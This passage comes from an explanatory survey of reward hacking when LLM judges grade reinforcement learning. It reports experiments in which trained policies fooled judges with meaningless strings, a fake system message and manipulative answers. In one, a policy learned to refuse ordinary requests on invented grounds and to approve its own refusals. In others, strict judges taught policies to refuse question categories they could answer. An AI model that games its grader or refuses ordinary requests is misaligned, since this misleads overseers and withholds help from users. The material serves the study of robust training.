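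The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 GRPO steps each. Four judges trained all three policies on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and the other three trained them on hard problems only (9 runs). The remaining three runs used a policy fine-tuned without any patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. A program identified wrong answers by checking them against the correct ones, and its results did not affect the reward.

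The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, a measure that combines a pattern's false-positive rate with its frequency in the starting policy. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest frequency in only two, and in five runs it ranked first on neither.

Exposure also explains a result that Huang and colleagues could not. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the two judges from that study. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and an opening phrase on 61%, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in only one. That was the only run in which the original judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest value at which a policy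 adopted any pattern in the main runs.

Exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate at predicting whether a pattern will be exploited. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which pattern is exploited first. The 12 successes are not fully independent, because they come from only three starting policies.

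Six more runs each started from a different policy and used only two patterns. The experimenters chose pairs in which the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and that pattern took hold within the predicted range of steps. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

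| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Appeal to authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lone bracket | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
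| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven attempts, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

GRPO's advantage formula explains much of the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

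√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This version uses the sample standard deviation, so the values are slightly smaller than in the earlier example with headings. On a hard problem, a meaningless string may be the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.5. In the first ten steps of the runs, the three judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted string's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

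How often the judge rejects the string also matters, because a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. If the judge accepts a string 60% of the time and accepts 20% of all answers, the string's average advantage is about (0.60 − 0.20)/0.40 = 1.0. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers, the average advantage is about (0.60 − 0.64)/0.48 = −0.1, so training makes the string slightly rarer. On easy problems, an honest attempt earns more reward than such a string. Exposure leaves out this comparison. A score that included it separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

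The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training with a single source. Still, the result fits Zhou's finding that a lenient judge is most dangerous on tasks that the policy usually fails. It also shows why auditing only the starting policy is not enough. *SimHack* (2026) likewise reports that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different steps, depending on the training prompts, their order and settings such as the learning rate.

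### How much depends on the seeded patterns

Lyu and colleagues found that, without the added patterns, the policy produced such strings in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that took hold first. The three control runs, which used the most easily fooled judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

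The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy exploits once it regularly produces several, not how often that situation arises. Larger doses led to more exploitation, as expected, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). In the main runs, patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer would overlook. The two-pattern runs are more realistic because patterns replaced only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues compare this with an experiment on code in which hacking returned during reinforcement learning when hacking examples made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data.

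Both earlier studies show that policies can find such strings without seeding. Scale may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues'. At a rate of one in 9,200, it would have produced about 400 meaningless answers by step 450. Patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers, so a large run could plausibly produce enough rewarded answers for a rare pattern to take hold. The comparison is rough, because larger batches also dilute the effect of each rewarded answer.

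Zhao and colleagues' run generated at most 120,000 answers, so scale can't explain its collapse. Their policy must have produced the opening phrase more often or needed fewer rewards to collapse. It started from a pretrained model, whereas Lyu and colleagues' policy had already been instruction-tuned. A pretrained model may be more likely to stop after an opening phrase, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how often theirs did so before reinforcement learning.

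Some newer judges accept few of these strings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems but almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one opening phrase on 1.5% of problems, a one-word verdict on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. These rates were so low that Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it. But these tests cover only the 14 known patterns, and a search aimed at a particular judge can find others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study whose automated search found strings that raised the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. With more realistic strings, the rate was 28% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

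### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

A developer who discovers an exploit might write a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the exploited runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

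Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs, but it didn't correctly predict the false-positive rate in any of them. In the fourth run, it wrongly predicted a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all answers in that run, so the message had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first takeover. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. In the table's Qwen2.5 7B run, for example, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers at the start, so both the lone bracket (69%) and the opening phrase (86%) earned more than average. The bracket spread first because the policy produced it more often. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, and the bracket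 lost its advantage. The opening phrase kept its advantage and had replaced the bracket by step 300.

A second pattern can also take over only if the policy still produces it. In one of the runs with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 90% of the time the judge accepted the claim that a proof exists, but the claim had disappeared from the policy's answers before training could reinforce it. This is hard to predict from an audit before training, because it depends on how quickly the first pattern crowds out the others.

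## Reasoning judges and invented refusals

Many of the judges that accepted wrong answers or meaningless strings could do little or no reasoning before giving a verdict. A judge that writes out its reasoning first might notice a missing result or a skipped step. *Think-RM* (2025) describes reward models that reason first as more robust to unfamiliar answers than ordinary reward models, which often overfit to patterns in their training data. But most of the evidence for reasoning judges came from fixed test sets, where no policy had been trained against the judges.

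In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale University, compared judges with and without reasoning. They tested the judges in training, on general requests whose answers a program can't mark right or wrong.

### Small judges that imitate a large one

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a model takes the place of human annotators. Here that model, the "gold-standard" judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It supplied the labels for training smaller judges and later scored the policies trained against those judges. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so the smaller judges could learn from that as well as from its scores.

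The gold-standard judge gave answers from a pool of language models a score from 0 to 9. The experimenters used about 164,000 of these scored answers to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and score. They then went through GRPO with the reward

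reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

An error of one point lowers the reward by about 0.01, an error of three points lowers it by 0.11, and an invalid score gets a reward of −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed verdicts. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those that repeated themselves without stopping, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

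The experimenters then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score, as in Lee and colleagues' direct scoring. At intervals, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. Reasoning judges made training compute-intensive. One run used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours.

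### Similar agreement, different results in training

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, reported here as 100, and chance agreement gives 0. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models generally agreed better with the gold standard when they reasoned, but fine-tuning removed most of the difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8, while the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.9 and 89.3. A developer with only these figures might well have chosen the 14-billion-parameter judge over the 4-billion one, especially since the larger judge doesn't write out reasoning.

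The two kinds of judge produced very different results in training. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, which fits Wang's finding in arithmetic that larger judges from the same family accept fewer wrong answers. But every one of these policies showed severe reward hacking by the end, even with the largest judge.

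With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the training reward also approached its maximum, but the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

No one could have predicted this from the agreement figures, because they came from other models' answers. If one in 1,000 of those answers were of a particular kind, a sample of 738 would include none of that kind about 48% of the time. A policy writes at least 1.2 million answers over 1,200 steps. At the same rate, more than 1,000 of them would be of that kind, and far more once the judge began to reward it.

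### What the rising score measured

The researchers read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and then approved its own refusals. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem when measured only by the gold standard.

Such an answer is useless to someone who makes an ordinary request, so this is also reward hacking. The gold-standard score revealed the hacking with the non-reasoning judges, but not here, because the gold-standard judge also mistakenly scored these answers highly.

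The gold-standard judge had several defences. Early trial runs had already produced manipulative answers, so its prompt included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt several times to target the new pattern, and added rules to the higher-priority part of the prompt. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads. The judge still failed to detect the pattern, even at its highest reasoning effort.

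### A high rank on Arena-Hard

The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative writing prompts and 500 harder prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It judges every pair in both orders and chooses among five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*). The policy had never trained against GPT-4.1, and the judge it did train against scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them.

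Liu and colleagues also trained a second Llama policy with a judge that compares answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. This takes at least 28 comparisons per group instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
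| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. In creative writing, the policy that refused on invented grounds won about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, which was the judge. The untrained Llama policy is not among the comparison models, but the much larger related model in the last row of the table gives a rough idea of its level. The policy trained with the pairwise judge nearly matched o3 on both sets of prompts, again by manipulating the judge.

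These scores include a statistical correction for length and formatting. Without it, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on the hard prompts. The correction lowered the scores but could not reveal that the policy was exploiting the judge, because it adjusts only for length and formatting.

Chance cannot explain the results either. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times on the 500 hard prompts, with the same instructions and the same answers from two ordinary models. On average, the result for 21.2% of the prompts switched among win, tie and loss from one run to another, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. A bias does not cancel out, so repeating the benchmark would reproduce it.

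Using a different judge may not help either. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score changed by just 0.18 points, but the outcome changed for 38.3% of prompts. Two judges can agree on an overall score while disagreeing about many individual answers. Their agreement on ordinary answers is also no evidence that either would resist being fooled by a policy trained to deceive a judge.

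Arena-Hard instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging responses to the hard prompts, but not before judging creative writing. This may have contributed to the first policy's lower score on the hard prompts, though the baseline and the kind of task also differ. The instruction did not stop the pairwise policy from misleading GPT-4.1, even though committing to an answer first had protected judges in arithmetic. In the judgment that Liu and colleagues print, the policy's text had influenced the answer GPT-4.1 wrote.

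The exploit transferred less well from the policies based on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, which did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The researchers attribute this to differences between the starting models.

### Which parts of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues then changed the judges in several ways to find out why reasoning judges led to higher gold-standard scores. The table lists the main variants.

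| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Becomes very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Becomes very high |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
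| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length version |

The GRPO-only judges reasoned before scoring but had never seen the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them behaved much like those trained against judges without reasoning, so reasoning alone did not produce the high scores. Two judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well but led to opposite results: the 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with GRPO (86.0) and the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning (85.9). In one test, Qwen3 4B served as a reasoning judge without any fine-tuning. The rewards it gave rose quickly, but the gold-standard score improved only slightly.

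Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective, and that such detailed supervision may be critical. A less favourable explanation is that a small judge that learns to reason like the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, may also acquire its blind spots. The policy never trained against gpt-oss-120b, so it must have found its exploit by fooling the small judge. Policies trained with the other judges may have exploited weaknesses that the gold standard did not share, and been penalised for it. GPT-4.1 also accepted the manipulative answers, so the blind spot is not unique to gpt-oss-120b. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it measures success with the same gold-standard judge whose reasoning the small judges copied.

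Rubrics did not make up for a judge's lack of reasoning. The gold-standard judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge received this list during both its own training and the policy's training. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and that of the fine-tuned judge from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies still exploited the fine-tuned judge with rubrics, even though it had the highest agreement in the table.

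On average, policies earned higher gold-standard scores when the judges used to train them reasoned longer. The experimenters had the gold-standard judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of examples. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards soonest and showed the worst hacking. Medium effort helped, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy, but the average result was still below that of high effort. The low-effort judge also learned from fewer examples, 125,000 against about 165,000 for the other two, so reasoning length may not account for the whole difference. Policies trained with high-effort judges earned their scores through manipulation, so their higher gold-standard scores do not mean that more reasoning led to better answers.

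Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached higher peak gold-standard scores than those trained with its non-reasoning version. Their scores then fell, though less severely than under the non-reasoning version.

A KL penalty did not prevent the decline under non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter judge, and found similar reward hacking each time. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result.

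*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also compares judges fine-tuned to answer immediately with judges trained with GRPO to think first. It states that its design does not isolate the effect of the reasoning format. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues has the same limitation, because their reasoning judges also had more information to learn from and a second stage of training. Only the extra experiments with GRPO-only judges begin to separate the effect of reasoning from those other differences.

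### When the gold standard shares the flaw

A judge's bias can be divided into a part that the gold-standard judge shares and a part that it does not. Leaving out noise, the two scores are

training judge's score = true quality + shared bias + training judge's own bias

gold-standard score = true quality + shared bias + gold standard's own bias

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's removes any bias they share, along with true quality. Suppose a policy's ordinary answers deserve a 6 and both judges give them a 6. After training, the policy writes refusals that deserve a 0, and both judges give them a 9. The gold-standard score has risen by 3 points while true quality has fallen by 6, yet the difference between the judges is still zero. If the gold standard had given the refusals a 2, the 7-point difference between the judges would have revealed the problem.

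A fall in an AI gold standard's score while the training reward rises is fairly good evidence of hacking, although the gold standard may be penalizing some harmless habit of the trained policy. A rise in the gold-standard score is weaker evidence of improvement, because a bias shared by the two judges can also produce it. The decline under non-reasoning judges is therefore easier to trust than the apparent success of reasoning judges. The gold-standard judge's size doesn't change this, since it had 15 times as many parameters as the Llama policy and still gave high scores to that policy's deceptive outputs.

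A measure of quality that involves no AI judge avoids this problem. Kenton and colleagues checked final answers in mathematics against reference answers and tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answers' correctness. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily when the policy trained against the judge alone, even though they averaged eight verdicts for every answer. They also point out that without true labels, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

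Most of the requests in the experiment by Liu and colleagues have no reference answers, so human ratings would be the nearest equivalent. The researchers read the answers themselves but collected no other human ratings, so it is unclear whether the slow rise in the gold-standard score before step 700 reflected real improvement. Having people rate answers from saved checkpoints, without knowing which policy wrote them, could show whether reasoning judges help for a time before the manipulation takes over.

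The study also does not show whether newer or larger judges would resist the same policies, since its gold standard and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025 and no reasoning judge used in training had more than 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on manipulative answers, updating their prompts or rubrics as the policy changes, and combining several judges or prompts, but they tested none of these remedies in policy training. Wang cites one encouraging result for the first remedy. In the 2025 study *AdvJudge-Zero*, a hardened judge prevented sudden rises in false positives during GRPO on mathematics. However, the exploits in that study were short strings, which are easier to recognise than a plausible refusal.

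## Correct answers a judge doubts, and the categories a model then refuses

A judge that rejects correct answers can also mislead a policy, especially one that is free to decline a question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected eleven correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained policy then refused almost every question of that kind, although it still knew the answers.

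### Why the judges had to be strict

Each run trained a policy, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, using GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public datasets (PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open), then tested it on about 750 other questions. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the policy has a better than 50% chance of being right.

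Across 814 runs, the verdicts came from an answer key (a program that matches answers against reference strings), five reference-free judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and graders whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand. Each smaller judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct and accepts the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold.

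An acceptance threshold of 0.5, the obvious choice, fails to teach a policy when to abstain. At that threshold on PopQA, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 87% of Llama's right answers but also 49% of its wrong ones. A policy with only a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.60 by answering, more than the 0.5 it earns for "I don't know". After training, the policy answered 99% of new questions.

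Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted a chosen share of the untrained policy's answers. At the 35% cut, the judge accepts about 35% of them, and at the key-matched cut, it accepts as many as are correct according to the answer key. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA with the Qwen judge. True reward is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100; the untrained model scores 80.7.

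| Judge's cut (threshold) | Right training answers rejected | Wrong training answers accepted | "I don't know" on new questions | Wrong answers on new questions | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.50) | 13% | 49% | 1% | 18% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Key-matched (0.80) | 26% | 18% | 26% | 6% | 81.0 | 42% |
| 50% (0.94) | 42% | 6% | 48% | 2% | 74.3 | 88% |
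| 35% (0.98) | 56% | 2% | 61% | 0.4% | 69.0 | 98% |

A judge that is strict enough has to reject some right answers. About 83% of Llama's sampled answers were right, and at the 35% cut this judge accepted 37% of all answers. Any judge that accepts so few must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83 = 55% of the right ones. This one rejected 56%, so its error rate alone is not evidence of bias. The bias is in which right answers it rejected. It rated many of them as very probably correct. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was 0.98.

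Two other ways of making the policy more cautious worked less well. The Qwen judge still accepted 76% of Llama's answers at the default threshold when told to accept an answer only if it was certain. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85 caused no particular loss of correct answers about the capitals of former states, but lenient judges still rewarded wrong answers. The Qwen policy trained with this reward and the Qwen judge answered 33% of new questions wrongly, compared with 16% for the policy trained with the same reward and the answer key.

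### Twelve training answers

The PopQA training set has 17 questions about the capitals of former states, and the policy answered 12 of them correctly before training. For a separate test, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama named the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of the twelve training answers. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals but only 1% of the present-day ones. Before training, Llama had named the capitals of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam correctly in all 32 samples. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" to all three, but still gave Astana for Kazakhstan. With three other judges at the same cut, Llama refused to name 89% to 94% of the former-state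 capitals it had known. The Qwen policy refused 53% to 82%, depending on the judge.

The training had hardly affected the policy's knowledge. When the experimenters blocked the trained Llama from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

Strictness explains part of the loss. When trained with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall refusal rate, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut, then changed only its verdicts on those twelve. These runs used no judge, and each figure is the average of two runs.

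| Rejected among the twelve | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| Eight | 91% | 81% |
| All twelve | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama, copying the Qwen judge's rejections at the more lenient key-matched cut. The policy refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Across three runs of each condition, the refusal rate was at least 79% with the rejections and at most 13% without them.

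Which questions a policy refuses also depends on which other answers the grader rejects. One grader rejected whole kinds of question but no capitals. Policies trained with this grader answered "I don't know" to roughly 70% of new questions but refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another grader scattered its rejections, rejecting eight of Llama's twelve former-state answers and two thirds of its other capital answers. Llama then refused most capitals of both kinds. It treated former states differently from present-day ones only when the grader rejected the former-state answers and mostly accepted the present-day ones.

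### Why overall figures hide the loss

In the lenient experiment, the policies that came to refuse the category answered "I don't know" to 6% of the ordinary test questions, compared with 8% for those that still answered it. Only 11 of the 750 test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so refusing all of them barely changes the total. Reward measured by the answer key was 71.4 for the policies that refused the category and 74.1 for the others, but a developer would need a second run for comparison to notice the difference.

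The same is true of the live judges. At the 35% cut, policies trained with these judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections and the same overall refusal rate. The judges changed which questions the policies refused without much changing how many.

At the key-matched cut from the first table, Llama lost 42% of the former-state capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. The loss with the Qwen judge ranged from 10% to 68% over five runs. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, Llama lost only 3% and 7% at this cut, but about 90% at the 35% cut. A developer could easily choose the key-matched cut because it reduces wrong answers to a third and lowers true reward by less than a point compared with the default.

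Besides answers about former states, the judges at the 35% cut also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 new PopQA questions, including country questions that Llama had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training. Policies trained with the judges refused 83% of those country questions, compared with 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for policies trained with the answer key. At the key-matched cut, this category showed no extra loss.

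### Why the policy ends up more extreme than its judge

At the 35% cut, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals where its own judge would have accepted the answer, but it answered most of the questions about present-day capitals where the judge would have rejected it. For example, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. On these same questions, the policy trained with that judge refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

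The rewards give one reason for this. On a new question, the policy has only the question and its own confidence to go on. At the OLMo judge's acceptance rate, a right answer about a former state earns 0.16 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. If the policy can recognise these questions, it earns more by refusing all of them, even though the judge accepts some right answers. A right answer about a present-day state earns 0.54 on average, so the policy earns more by answering every question in that category.

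This calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Yue and Vance tested a rule based on expected reward, but it did not explain the differences between judges. The Qwen policy was also less extreme than Llama. In seven of eight comparisons, it refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected. At the 35% cut, however, it still refused 31% to 58% of the ones its judge would have accepted.

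### Which errors carry over to new questions

Yue and Vance compared errors by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means the error has no effect on new questions, and a ratio of 1 means it affects them as much as it affects the training questions.

| Error in the grader's verdicts | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by an arbitrary fixed rule | 0.01 |
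| Right answers rejected on a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts more often than the others | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Wrong answers a judge accepts, including errors that all the judges share | 0.26 |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 0.67 |
| Right answers rejected on eight recognisable kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

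The arbitrary rule used a scrambling function that no policy could predict to accept a fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for the training questions, and this did not help it on new ones.

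A judge's preference for a certain form of answer spreads easily because a policy can use that form on any question. Training with a grader that accepted long wrong answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In a more extreme case, a smaller policy trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. A change in form can also improve accuracy. With the OLMo judge, Llama's answers to NQ-open questions doubled in length to full sentences, and about a third of the answered questions it had previously got wrong came out right. Yue and Vance read fourteen of these answers and found that most were real corrections, though a few counted as correct only because the scoring was generous.

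Whether a judge's errors spread to a policy depends on whether the policy can detect their pattern from the question or from the form of its own answer. False rejections are not inherently more likely to spread than false acceptances, and a direct test found no clear difference between them.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this difference in single training updates, where unrelated errors mostly cancel across a batch of questions but errors with a common pattern add up. On mathematics problems, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct verdicts left the update's direction intact. Reversing the same share systematically, by rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, destroyed that direction.

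Their account also allows for errors that build up when training repeats questions. Yue and Vance found that policies learned the rewarded wrong answers mainly when they saw a question again. Refusals did not depend on repetition, and on TriviaQA they were about as strong after one pass through 3,840 questions as after five passes through 750.

Policies also learn little from a judge's correct verdicts on single answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, sampling 32 answers per question from the untrained model and having it abstain where they agreed least, on the same share of questions as the trained policy. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above it, but neither advantage was statistically clear.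 The graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a policy trained to abstain was no better at choosing what to withhold than a strong confidence score applied to the untrained model's answers. But training improved the answers themselves more than it did in Yue and Vance's experiments, with a net gain of about five correct answers per 100 answered.

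### When false rejections only delay learning

In another setting, false rejections did little lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on arithmetic with a checker whose errors they controlled. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. False acceptances did more harm, making accuracy plateau or collapse.

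The difference probably comes from how each policy could avoid rejection. The arithmetic policy could keep its correct answer and change the language, and it earned nothing for giving up. In the trivia experiments, a judge tended to give similar scores to different right answers to the same question, so rewording did little to avoid rejection, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Egashira and colleagues also note that a policy can't improve on a domain where the checker rejects everything.

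### A vote of five judges, and an answer key with errors

Combining judges did not remove the problem. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of their five small judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The Qwen policy refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. Across all answers, the vote was better than any single judge at telling right from wrong, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve training answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. The judges often wrongly rejected the same answers, much as the arithmetic panels wrongly accepted the same ones. When one of four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

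Answer keys also wrongly reject correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that the checker wrongly rejected more than 38% of the model's responses in one mathematics data set, which slowed learning. In the trivia experiments, the NQ-open key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because they did not match its short reference strings. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama answered "I don't know" to 70% of new questions and ended slightly below its untrained score. Four of six Qwen runs refused every question. Those four had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

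### The policy's own vote as the grader

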